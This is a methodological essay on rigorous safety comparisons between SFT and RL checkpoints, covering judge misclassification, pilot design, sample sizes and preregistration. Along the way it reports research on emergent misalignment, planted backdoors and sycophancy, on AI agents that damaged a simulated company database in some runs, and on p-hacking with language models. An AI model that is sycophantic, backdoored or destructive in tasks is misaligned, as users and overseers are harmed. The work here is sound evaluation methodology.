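### When the judge's errors differ between checkpoints

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity $t$ is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. If $U$ is the true unsafe rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\widehat{U} = sU + (1-t)(1-U).$$

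If $s$ and $t$ are the same for both checkpoints, the measured difference is $(s+t-1)$ times the true one. Any judge that does better than chance then gets the direction of the difference right but understates its size.

This protection disappears if the judge's error rates differ between checkpoints. Suppose that SFT and RL both respond unsafely to 10% of prompts and that the judge detects 90% of the unsafe responses from each. Its specificity is 99% for SFT but 94% for RL, perhaps because RL has learned to refuse with long explanations that mention the dangerous subject. The measured unsafe rates are then 9.9% and 14.4%. The judge classifies about 96% of all responses correctly, but its errors produce a false rise of 4.5 points, which exceeds the team's margin.

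Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. According to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference in the judge's errors between the models determines the bias, so high overall accuracy does not prevent it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

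Latif and colleagues report a worrying example. Three judges gave these unsafe rates to OLMo 3 Base and to two checkpoints trained with RL directly from it:

| Checkpoint | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL on general chat | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| RL on maths | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Haiku's labels indicate that RL on general chat made the model much less safe, GPT's show almost no change, and Opus's show an improvement. The judges may define harm differently, but under any one definition they can't all be right about the change. The example is limited because the paper doesn't give the sample sizes and Opus declined to label some responses on sensitive topics. The paper also reports rank correlations of 0.95–0.98 between the judges across checkpoints, so they order the checkpoints similarly overall. But a primary contrast involves only two checkpoints,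 and a high correlation across many doesn't guarantee that the judges agree about those two.

Latif and colleagues also examined 246 disagreements between judges and found that in 134 of them, only Haiku chose "unsafe", often for borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful topic. Haiku might therefore rate a checkpoint as less safe if it learned to explain its refusals at length. Errors can also vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that how much judges disagree depends on the safety criterion, so an average over all responses can hide a problem that mainly affects one checkpoint.

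To measure the errors, the team needs people to label a sample of responses from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The sample should include responses that the judge called safe, since otherwise nobody would find the harmful ones it missed. With estimates of $s$ and $t$, the team can solve the equation above for the true rate:

$$U = \frac{\widehat{U} + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

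*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and reporting a confidence interval. The correction needs separate judge error rates for each checkpoint. In the example, using separate rates recovers the true rate of 10% for both checkpoints, while using a single average specificity of 96.5% would widen the false gap between them from 4.5 to 5.2 points.

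### The same responses under three safety judges

*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post, shows how much a safety result can depend on the judge. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in many areas after training on bad examples from only one. The post reports on 400 new responses to open-ended questions, generated with a published model trained on risky financial advice. A judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

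| Judge | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o | 39 of 396 (9.85%) |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 (5.75%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 400 (0.50%) |

GPT-OSS and Llama both scored every response in the same set, yet one judge's rate is more than eleven times the other's. The fixed thresholds probably contribute, since two judges could rank the responses in much the same order and still differ on how many score below 30.

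The original paper reported a rate of about 21.5% with an earlier version of GPT-4o as the judge, which the author could no longer access. The drop to 9.85% could therefore come from the new responses, the new judge or both, and nobody can separate the two effects without the old judge. Pinning a snapshot at L1 helps only as long as the provider keeps it available. The author recommends using an open judge with fixed weights and writing specific criteria for each question.

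The evidence is limited to one model and one set of new responses. The author checked 100 responses by hand, deliberately including many disputed ones, and found that GPT-4o missed some misaligned responses. Because there was only one annotator, this check can't establish which rate is correct, and the author does not present it as a refutation of emergent misalignment.

### What the hypothetical team should measure

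The team can make most of these measurements in its pilot, when it may look at labels under a registered plan:

| Measurement | How the team makes it |
|---|---|
| Judge repeatability | Label the same stored responses several times, and report changed labels and the change in the estimated difference |
| Variation in responses | Generate new responses from the same checkpoint with the same settings |
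| Judge error by checkpoint | Have people label a sample from each checkpoint without seeing its name |
| Sensitivity to the answer format | Swap the letters or the order of "safe" and "unsafe" |
| Stability over time | Label a fixed set of stored responses at the start, middle and end of the study |

The evaluation should mix responses from all checkpoints in random order before sending them to the judge. If the judge's labelling temporarily becomes less accurate or the server is busy, this will then affect the checkpoints about equally. Labelling all SFT responses on Monday and all RL responses on Tuesday would make a change in the judge between the two days look like an effect of training.

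Planted answers also need to vary enough to cover the forms of harm that the prompts are likely to produce. Zhu and Zhang gave their judge correct solutions alongside solutions with deliberate errors of known size. Larger errors were usually no easier to detect than smaller errors of the same type. For one type, the judge ranked the correct solution above those with the largest errors only a third of the time, which is worse than chance. A safety judge that catches six sets of blatantly harmful instructions may similarly miss harmful advice in a story or a translation.

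## Designing and registering the pilot

The hypothetical team has passed its smoke test and knows which sources of error to measure, but not how many prompts the main study needs. To find out, it registers a pilot with 100 harmful prompts and sends each one to all four checkpoints. Suppose the prompts for all three stages come from the public part of AILuminate, with no overlap between stages.

### What the pilot may estimate

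A pilot should estimate the quantities that determine how large the main study has to be and whether it can work at all:

| Quantity | Use in planning |
|---|---|
| Discordance: the share of prompts on which SFT and RL get different safety labels | Number of prompts |
| Floor rate: the share of prompts with safe responses from both | Whether the prompts are hard enough to show a change |
| Ceiling rate: the share of prompts with unsafe responses from both | Whether the prompts are too hard to show a change |
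| Missing responses and labels | Number of spare prompts |
| Noise floor of the judge and of the responses | Number of judge calls and of responses per prompt |
| Cost | The largest study the team can afford |

A high floor rate limits what the main study can find. Every discordant prompt has exactly one unsafe response, so discordance can't exceed the sum of the two unsafe rates. OLMo 3 Instruct had unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% after RL, so at most 6.9% of those prompts could be discordant. A rate that starts at 3.0% also has no room for a 4-point drop, though it could rise by that much. If the floor or ceiling rate is too high, the team can switch to harder or easier prompts, provided it bases that decision only on these rates.

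The team counts missing data in pairs. If the pilot loses a share $m$ of its pairs, a main study that needs $n$ complete pairs should start with $n/(1-m)$ prompts. The extra prompts restore the sample size, but they don't restore the mix of prompts if the lost pairs come mostly from difficult prompts.

The pilot produces 400 responses, and labeling them takes 2,000 judge calls if each label is the majority of five. The team should time generation and judging separately. In the pilot described in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, evaluation took between 45% and 71% of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, although the study's main compute measure counted only training.

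### What the contrast must not decide

The team must choose the judge, the exclusion rules and the primary endpoint before it sees which checkpoint looks safer. The primary endpoint is the outcome that decides the main hypothesis, here the difference in answer-only unsafe rates between the RL and SFT checkpoints.

As with the smoke test, using new prompts later does not correct a biased choice of judge or exclusion rule. Suppose most of RL's unsafe responses in the pilot answer requests framed as fiction, and the team then decides that fiction should not count as harm. The new rule will remove the same kind of failure from the main study, and readers will not be able to tell from the final p value.

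The 4-point margin also has to stay, because a team that sees a 6-point rise might be tempted to call anything below 8 points unimportant.

The team can prepare for faults the pilot is likely to reveal by registering fallback rules. For example, a second judge could replace the first if more than four of 200 labels change on repetition, regardless of which checkpoint looks safer. If the pilot reveals a fault the team did not foresee, the team can fix it, register a new version, run the pilot again on different prompts and report both versions.

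If the pilot suggests a new hypothesis, the team can test it on new prompts, provided it discloses that the hypothesis came from the pilot. The team should keep the original hypothesis alongside the new one or say that the original was dropped. Otherwise readers can't tell that the team changed its question because of the pilot results.

### Pilots with and without the contrast

A blind pilot hides the difference between the checkpoints from the team, while an open pilot reports it. Both need a registration, and most of its content is the same:

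| | Blind pilot | Open pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the team sees | Discordance, floor and ceiling rates, missing data and cost, for the two checkpoints together | Also each checkpoint's unsafe rate and the difference |
| What it fixes beforehand | Endpoint, judge, exclusions, margin and fallback rules | The same |
| How the results set the design | A formula for the sample size, and the largest affordable study | The same, with a statement that the observed difference won't enter the formula |
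| What else it registers | Which numbers a script may print, and who can see the checkpoint names | How it will analyse the difference, and that it will report the result in either direction |
| What happens to new ideas | The team will have few, because it can't compare the checkpoints | It lists them as products of the pilot and tests them on new prompts |

The EEG proposal *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* is a good model for the blind kind. In the proposed experiment, a person waits for a signal while electrodes record brain activity. The researchers fix their measurement before a computer randomly draws the remaining delay until the signal. The experiment tests whether information from before the draw is enough to explain the measurement. If it is, the measurement should not be related to the delay drawn afterwards.

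In this design, "label-blind" means that the pilot does not use the delays. The equivalent in a checkpoint study is to hide the checkpoint names, so a blind pilot can use the judge's safety labels as long as nobody on the team can connect them to SFT or RL. Xiao's script followed the same principle by counting disagreements without revealing their direction.

The proposal restricts the pilot to estimating feasibility. The researchers must choose the time window, electrodes, preprocessing, exclusions and fallback rules before the delays can influence those choices. They may not search for the measurement most closely related to the delay, because a test of that measurement would no longer be independent of the result.

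They can still check whether the analysis would detect an effect. The proposal adds an artificial effect of known size to simulated data, runs the complete analysis, and counts how often it wrongly concludes that no important effect exists. One method can rule out only effects of at least 15 microvolts per second of delay, and another only those of at least 30. The hypothetical team could do something similar with a script that randomly swaps the checkpoint names within each pair, which removes any systematic difference between checkpoints from the pilot data. The script can then change enough labels to create a 4-point difference and test how often the planned analysis finds it.

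In the EEG design, the researchers fix the measurement before the delay exists, a protection that a checkpoint study lacks. Checkpoints exist from the start and may have a recognisable style, so someone outside the team should do the reading and give the team only counts. The proposal gives a clear rule for a blind pilot, but it contains no data from people and so no evidence about how well a team would follow the rule.

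### What 100 prompts can show

Suppose that the pilot finds the following:

| | RL safe | RL unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT safe** | 80 | 9 |
| **SFT unsafe** | 3 | 8 |

A blinded team learns that 12 prompts are discordant, 80 are at the floor and eight are at the ceiling. It knows that the unsafe rates differ by at most 12 percentage points, but not which rate is higher.

An open team sees unsafe rates of 11% for SFT and 17% for RL, a difference of 6 points. The standard error is

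$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.034,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 12.7 points. The exact McNemar test gives $p = 0.15$. These data are compatible with no change and with a rise of three times the margin.

The team shouldn't use the pilot's p value to decide whether to continue. With 12 discordant pairs, the test is significant only if at least ten favor the same checkpoint. If RL were truly 4 points worse, a pilot with 12 discordant pairs would give a significant result about 18% of the time. A team that continued only after a significant pilot would therefore abandon most studies of a difference it considers important.

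A gate that requires a promising estimate causes a different problem. If the true difference is 4 points, pilots of this size that show at least 4 points will show between 6 and 7 on average. A team that went ahead only after such results would usually overestimate the effect when it began the main study. If it also pooled the pilot data with the new data, the final estimate would include part of that error.

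### How many prompts the main study needs

The sample-size formula follows from the prompt-by-prompt comparison. Each prompt scores +1 if only the RL response is unsafe, −1 if only the SFT response is, and 0 if the labels agree. The average score is the difference in unsafe rates. If $\psi$ is the discordance and $\delta$ the true difference, the variance of a single score is $\psi-\delta^2$, which equals $\psi$ when the checkpoints are equally safe.

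At the two-sided 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{\psi/n}$. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

$$\delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{\psi-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Solving for the number of prompts gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

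The team has already set $\delta$ at 4 points, the smallest difference it considers important. The pilot only has to estimate $\psi$, and a blind pilot can do that as well as an open one. With $\psi = 0.12$, the formula gives about 587 prompts.

The discordance is uncertain too. With 12 discordant prompts out of 100, its 95% interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Planning for the upper limit takes about 970 prompts, 65% more. An open team might instead enter the observed difference of 6 points, which would reduce the study to about 260. The consequences are clear if the true difference is 4 points:

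| Planned for | Prompts | Power if discordance is 12% | Power if discordance is 19.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, 12% discordance | 587 | 80% | 59% |
| 4 points, 19.8% discordance | 970 | 95% | 80% |
| 6 points, 12% discordance | 260 | 46% | 30% |

The smallest study looks efficient only if the team treats a noisy estimate as exact. The team should use 970 prompts if it can run that many, since a study that is too large uses some extra computing time, but one that is too small may miss the effect. If the pilot lost 3% of its pairs, the main study should start with 1,000 prompts so that about 970 remain. AILuminate has enough, with 1,080 left after the smoke test and pilot. With four checkpoints and five judge calls per response, 1,000 prompts require 4,000 responses and 20,000 judge calls.

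SORRY-Bench would have been too small for this plan. Even with all 440 requests, the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power would be about 4.6 points at 12% discordance and 5.9 points at 19.8%. A team limited to that benchmark should register the larger detectable difference as a limitation rather than lower the required power until 440 requests are enough.

The formula is an approximation, and the exact McNemar test needs slightly more prompts. It also assumes that each prompt provides independent information. Rewording 50 requests in 20 styles gives 1,000 prompts, but a checkpoint that fails on one version of a request will often fail on others. If each request has $k$ versions and their scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, the required number rises by a factor of

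$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

With 20 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the study would need 2.9 times as many prompts. The team should therefore estimate this correlation in the pilot or use one version of each request.

### When a pilot costs more than it returns

Pilot data can also be a poor guide to other design choices. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies experiments in two waves, where a small pilot helps decide how to divide the participants in the main wave between treatment and control. An average is harder to estimate in a group with more variable outcomes, so that group should get more people. If the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ were known, the best share for the treatment group would be

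$$\pi^* = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_0}.$$

The obvious method, estimating both standard deviations in the pilot and putting them into the formula, can fail badly when the pilot is small. If everyone in one group has the same outcome, that group's estimated standard deviation is zero. The formula then assigns nobody to that group in the main wave, so the experiment can't estimate the treatment effect.

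Yamin's rule calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into the formula. When the pilot provides little information, both intervals cover the whole possible range, so the midpoints are equal and the rule splits the participants evenly. The split becomes less even only as the pilot rules out some values. For example, suppose a pilot with yes-or-no outcomes has two people per group, whose outcomes differ in the first group and match in the second. The obvious method would put everyone in the first group, while Yamin's rule would put about 54% there.

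In simulations based on four field experiments, the obvious method with a pilot of 30 had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine cases. An even split already loses little precision. In the two-group designs, its variance was at most 0.84% higher than that of the best possible split. On average, Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an even split.

A pilot also uses observations that could have gone into the main wave. If the experimenter discards the pilot data, a better split can repay the cost of the pilot only up to a certain size. Let $r$ be the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller. By Yamin's calculation, the pilot's share of the total budget can then be at most

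$$\frac{(r-1)^2}{2(r^2+1)}.$$

With a budget of 1,000 and one standard deviation twice the other, the limit is 100 observations. If the standard deviations are equal, the limit is zero. Yamin proves that for any pilot plan that can change the split, there is some population in which having no pilot does at least as well. Any case for a pilot therefore depends on an assumption about the outcomes or on how one weighs the possible losses.

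Yamin allows pilot data into the final estimate if the pilot comes from the same population and uses the same treatments and outcomes. The experimenter must then treat the two waves separately and combine them with weights fixed in advance, because simply merging the data can introduce bias. The staged design leaves the pilot out, so the hypothetical team loses 100 of its 1,200 prompts. This small loss is worth accepting because the final result then doesn't depend on anything the team saw while planning.

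For an experimenter with no prior information and a total budget of $n$ observations, Yamin's default is a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$, or 100 for a budget of 1,000. The hypothetical team's pilot is the same size, but the rule doesn't justify it, because the rule is for deciding how to split observations between groups, and in a paired study both checkpoints get every prompt. Even with separate prompts, unsafe rates of 11% and 17% would give such similar standard deviations that the limit would be about eight observations out of 1,000. A pilot for a checkpoint study is instead useful for the quantities listed earlier. Yamin's broader principle that a small pilot should change a design only as far as its uncertainty allows still applies, and it is a good reason to plan with the upper limit for discordance.

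Yamin also counted pilots in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. Of 10,905 trials first registered between 2016 and 2025, 991 (9.1%) reported a pilot, and only 24 used it to set the shares assigned to treatment and control. Most of the other 967 pilots helped refine treatments, logistics or sample sizes. Among the 399 pilots with a reported size, the median was 300 observations, and about a tenth had fewer than 30. A language model made the classifications, and Yamin checked 30 of those it had made with high confidence and agreed with 29. The counts are probably too low, since registrations often leave out informal pilots.

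### A registered pilot

The pilot in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* asked whether larger models need relatively more training to correct an unwanted behaviour. It used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for three behaviours, and five smaller chat models for the fourth, a planted backdoor. For each behaviour, the study fitted the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed target as

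$$B = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model.

The researchers based some design choices on earlier development runs with separate data. Because of these runs, they dropped a planned jailbreak category before registration. The runs also showed that scores on a planned competence check could change by up to 40 points between checkpoints even though the model had not lost the knowledge, so the researchers used the check only as a sensitivity analysis. This was a good use of early data because it fixed a faulty measurement before the registered runs began.

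The registration included capability guards, which stop a model from passing by becoming useless. A corrected model had to stay within 2 percentage points of its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the test for sycophancy, where the model chooses between answers A and B, the share of A answers had to stay between 30% and 70%, because a model could otherwise reach the target by always giving the same letter. The MMLU guard affected the results for the smallest model, which lost general ability during correction and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions. The hypothetical team's benign prompts have a similar purpose.

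The study also set in advance how to interpret the results. It would reach a verdict only if the whole interval for $\alpha$, adjusted for five analyses, lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

| Behaviour | Estimate of $\alpha$ | Adjusted interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
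| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | None | None | Undetermined |

The "undetermined" verdicts are a strength of the registration, since an estimate of 0.89 could easily have become a claim that sycophancy also gets relatively easier to correct. However, the registered intervals accounted for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test questions. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 questions. A later check that resampled the questions widened the interval to between 0.30 and 1.49 but didn't change the verdict. A pilot registration should therefore state which sources of variation its intervals leave out.

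The study reports three deviations. The budget limit rose from $200 to $300 while the runs were under way and after some results were known, so that steps already launched could finish. One run failed because the previous model was still in memory, and the study repeated it with the same seed. The study also added two sycophancy runs on the largest model, because the original single run had needed between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, far more than the next smaller models. Both added runs needed only 128 to 256 examples.

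Adding runs only where a result looks strange can introduce bias, for the same reason as checking only unwelcome results for errors. The study limited this risk by keeping the registered analysis as its main result and reporting the analysis with the added runs beside it. The added runs moved the estimate from 0.89 to 0.83, and the verdict remained undetermined. A better registration would have planned three runs for the largest model, or set a rule for adding runs whenever two neighbouring sizes differed by more than a set amount.

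### An unregistered pilot

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) openly reports a pilot that went wrong. The pilot compared a complete AI agent for security testing with four versions that each lacked one component. Moutesidis ran each of the five versions three times and used a scoring rule to judge how many of the reported findings were correct. He at first described the main comparison as "clean", but a critical review he requested from a language model rejected the pilot's central claims.

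The scoring rule was the most basic problem. Moutesidis wrote it after inspecting the runs, as a set of keyword tests tuned to the titles of those findings. Any finding that matched none of the tests counted as false. In seven of the 15 runs, the rule marked a finding as false although another part of the system had treated it as real. Changing how the evidence was packaged for scoring then moved the complete agent from the worst score of the five to the best. A checkpoint team would make the same mistake if it read its pilot responses, wrote judge instructions to fit them, and reported the resulting unsafe rates as measurements.

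The pilot also found that every run of the complete agent scored higher than every run without the component that checked findings. This sounds convincing, but six scores can be divided into two groups of three in

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

ways, and in two of them one group lies entirely above the other. Chance alone would therefore separate two equally good versions 10% of the time. Five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one complete separation is expected even if no component has any effect. The pilot found exactly one.

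The runs of each version were not independent either. The second and third started with information left over from earlier runs, so the three provided less evidence than three independent runs would have. A checkpoint study has a similar problem if responses to different prompts share a conversation history.

A smaller error was to count a missing measurement as a zero. The pilot report gave the number of contacts with forbidden computers as "zero times in 15 of 15 runs", but only 14 runs had been measured. The correct figure, none in 14, raises the 95% upper bound on the contact rate only from about 18% to 19%. But the unmeasured run was the first run of the complete agent, and nobody knows whether it contacted a forbidden computer.

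Registration would have fixed several of these faults by requiring a scoring rule, a list of comparisons and a plan for handling missing runs before the results existed. Three runs per version would still have been too few. Choosing an adequate number required a calculation like the one for discordant pairs, which would have ruled out most of the ten comparisons from the start.

Moutesidis now treats the pilot as a way to find defects to repair, not as evidence about any component. The registered study that followed tested one component with ten independent runs per version. With that many runs, the results of two versions would separate completely by chance about once in 92,000 comparisons.

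## Freezing and running the confirmatory protocol

After the pilot, the hypothetical team knows how many prompts it needs and how stable its judge is. It can now write the plan for the main study, freeze it and run it once. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the plan and the analysis code, and rehearse the analysis on invented labels.
2. Hash the code, the pool of unused prompts, the judge's instructions and the checkpoints' weights.
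3. Deposit the plan and the hashes with a third party.
4. Draw the prompts at random from the pool, and repeat the smoke test on its old prompts to check the frozen version.
5. Run every prompt through every checkpoint and the judge while the responses and labels stay sealed.
6. Open the labels after the last cell has finished, and run the analysis once.
7. Publish the verdict with a log of every deviation from the plan.

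### What the plan fixes

The team will run 1,000 of its 1,080 unused AILuminate prompts and expects about 970 complete pairs. These are the main entries in its plan:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The RL and SFT checkpoints have different unsafe rates |
| Primary contrast | $\Delta = U_{\mathrm{RL}} - U_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, for final answers only |
| Model formula | The mean of the paired scores (+1, 0 or −1), with a 95% interval |
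| Multiplicity | No correction for the single primary contrast; Holm's method for the two secondary ones |
| Equivalence margin | 4 percentage points in either direction |
| Exclusions | Rerun a failed response once with the same settings; drop the pair if a label is still missing |
| Missing data | No verdict if more than 4% of pairs are missing |
| Stopping rule | All 1,000 prompts, with no early stop and no extra prompts |

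Holm's method compares the smaller of the two secondary p values with 0.025 and, if it is below that threshold, compares the larger one with 0.05. The limit on missing data equals the margin, because losing more pairs than that could hide a difference that matters.

The interval is

$$\widehat{\Delta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\psi}-\widehat{\Delta}^2}{n}},$$

where $\widehat{\psi}$ is the observed share of discordant prompts and $n$ the number of complete pairs. The exact McNemar test can disagree with this interval in borderline cases, so the plan has to say which one decides. Here it is the interval. A team that takes several responses per prompt might instead fit a logistic regression with a term for each prompt's difficulty. The checkpoint effect would then be a change in log-odds, and the team would have to convert it before applying a margin in percentage points.

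A result that isn't significant does not show that safety stayed the same, because a small or noisy study would often give the same result. The equivalence margin lets the team distinguish the two cases:

| 95% interval for $\Delta$ | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Wholly above 0 | RL is less safe |
| Wholly below 0 | RL is safer |
| Includes 0 and stays between −4 and 4 | No difference of 4 points or more |
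| Includes 0 and extends beyond −4 or 4 | Undetermined |

If the checkpoints are equally safe and 12% of prompts are discordant, 970 pairs give the third verdict about 90% of the time. At 19.8% discordance, the upper limit from the pilot, the rate falls to about 60%. A team that mainly wants to show that nothing got worse should choose its sample size for that verdict too.

A plan written in prose can be ambiguous even if its writer thought it was exact. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Shiven Khurdi counted how often AI agents damaged a simulated company's database. Many pairs of model and task caused damage in some runs but not in others, so a single test run could miss the problem. The frozen plan required a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5 over the held-out pairs that caused damage. There were five such pairs. Counting each pair equally gives 0.575, which passes, but weighting the pairs by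 their number of damaging runs gives 0.494, which fails. Khurdi reports both figures and concedes that the wording doesn't settle which one to use. A formula in the plan would have specified the weighting.

The same plan has a good stopping rule. It set the number of runs at 32 instead of 16 for the most important task on two large models before any results existed. Khurdi argues that a researcher who collects more data only when an interval looks too wide still lets the results guide the collection.

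### A private git tag or a public registry

A git tag marks one exact version of the files in a code repository. It takes seconds to make and covers the code as well as the plan. But git takes its dates from the user's computer, so a private tag is weak evidence of when the plan existed. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted supply their own time stamps.

| | Private git tag | Public registry |
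|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the date | The team's computer | The registry |
| What it covers | Every file, including code and prompts | The plan and whatever the team attaches |
| Who can check it | The team, until it opens the repository | Anyone, once the entry is public |
| What happens to abandoned plans | The team can delete them unnoticed | Some registries eventually publish them |

Researchers can keep a registry entry private until the work is finished and still use its time stamp afterwards, so they need not avoid a registry for fear of losing an idea to competitors (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP Research*).

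A team could also cheat with a registry by registering many plans privately and showing only the successful one, but this is harder than deleting a tag. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and OSF makes entries public after an embargo.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its dated protocol files in place of a registry, with partial hashes for most of them. The list includes a null result, an unsupported hypothesis and a test that nobody ran. This makes it more informative than a list of successes, but readers have to trust the team that it is complete.

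The hypothetical team should use both methods by tagging the repository and then putting the hash of the tagged version in its registry entry. The registry provides the date, and the hash links that date to the exact code.

### One run, with the results closed

The hypothetical team deposits its plan before drawing its 1,000 prompts, so it can't pick prompts that suit its hypothesis. Narcis Marincat followed the same principle in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, which trained sixty small systems on an arithmetic task. Marincat hashed 38 files and had an outside archive store them before drawing the random seed that generated the task. A list of excluded seeds ruled out every seed from the development phase.

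Software should enforce the embargo on early results, because a promise not to look at them isn't enough. In Marincat's study, the software did not enforce the planned embargo, and 59 of the 60 evaluations ran too early. The hypothetical team should split the work into separate programs, one to generate and label the responses and another to calculate unsafe rates. The second program should require a key held by someone outside the team and should not run until every cell is finished. Marincat also used a lock file that stopped the verdict program from running twice. This prevents accidental reruns, but anyone can still copy the data and run the program elsewhere.

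If the test software fails after the run has begun and has to be fixed, the model no longer counts as held out under Khurdi's rule, even if nobody has read the results. This makes the rule easy to enforce, because nobody has to establish who saw the results. The test starts again on a fresh model, which the plan named in advance.

A checkpoint team can't replace its RL checkpoint, because the hypothesis is about that checkpoint. It would have to replace the prompts instead, and the hypothetical team will have only 80 left, so its rule for handling faults depends on whether the labels are still sealed. If a fault appears before the labels are unsealed, the team fixes it, reruns every affected checkpoint and logs the change. If a fault appears afterward, the corrected result is exploratory until the team repeats the test on new prompts.

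### Adding the pilot data

By default, the team should not add the pilot's 100 pairs to the main study, even though it has already paid for them. Suppose that in the main study 68 prompts are unsafe only at RL and 48 only at SFT. The difference is 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.2, and the verdict is "undetermined". Adding the pilot's 9 and 3 such prompts brings the counts to 77 and 51. The difference rises to 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.5, and the verdict becomes "RL is less safe".

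The extra data narrowed the interval by only about 5%. The verdict changed mainly because the pilot's estimate was high, and an open team knew that estimate when it wrote the plan. A team that decides whether to pool after seeing both sets of results can also choose between two analyses.

Pooling the pilot data with the main study's is defensible if the team registered it before the pilot, never saw the contrast in the pilot, and changed nothing afterwards that affects the labels, such as the judge, the settings or the source of prompts. Using the pilot's discordance to set the sample size does little harm. A team that pools should also report the main study's result on its own.

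A case in Khurdi shows why it helps to keep pilot and confirmatory data apart. The model Qwen3-32B caused damage in three of eight pilot runs of a task but in only one of 16 runs in a later, registered test. Pooling the runs would have given a rate of 17%. Khurdi downgraded the finding under a rule written beforehand, which said that zero or one damaging runs in the registered test would mean noise had inflated the pilot result.

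Keeping studies separate also keeps failures on the record. Marincat's sixty-run study repeated an earlier one that had formally failed, with a median accuracy of 0.6988 against a required 0.70. The new study passed the equivalent test. Marincat reports the two separately, and the earlier result still counts as a failure.

### What counts as new data

In a clinical trial, the outcomes don't exist when the researchers register their plan. Checkpoints usually do exist, and anyone can run them in secret. A confirmatory test therefore needs something else that is new:

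| New element | What a result can support |
|---|---|
| Unused prompts | A claim about these checkpoints, for this kind of request |
| New training seeds | A claim about the training recipe |
| Held-out models | A claim that the pattern also occurs in other models |
| A model not yet released | A prediction that nobody could have fitted to that model's behaviour |

Unused prompts are the easiest option but give the weakest protection, because researchers may already have seen how the same weights behave on similar requests. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises this problem for the whole field in a dialogue between a sceptic and a defender of preregistration. The sceptic argues that if researchers must register before the data exist, each dataset allows only one registered study. The defender replies that it would be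 good to push researchers to create new test sets. This is difficult for harmful requests, because somebody has to write them and check that they are harmful.

Testing held-out models one after another works well. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, tested the same claim on five models. The researchers wrote a separate plan for each model and used what they had learned from earlier models to set sensible thresholds for later ones. This is legitimate because they froze each plan before they had any held-out results for that model, but it probably made the later tests easier to pass than the first.

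### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, tests the strictest of these options. It addresses research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify documents. A dishonest researcher can p-hack by trying different prompts and settings until the model's answers support the desired conclusion. Under the proposed protocol, the researcher finishes developing the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

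Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the correct share is assumed to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

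When a configuration produced a successful hack on one model, it failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%, interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%). When a simulated cheat picked the most promising configuration, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It also detected real effects about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

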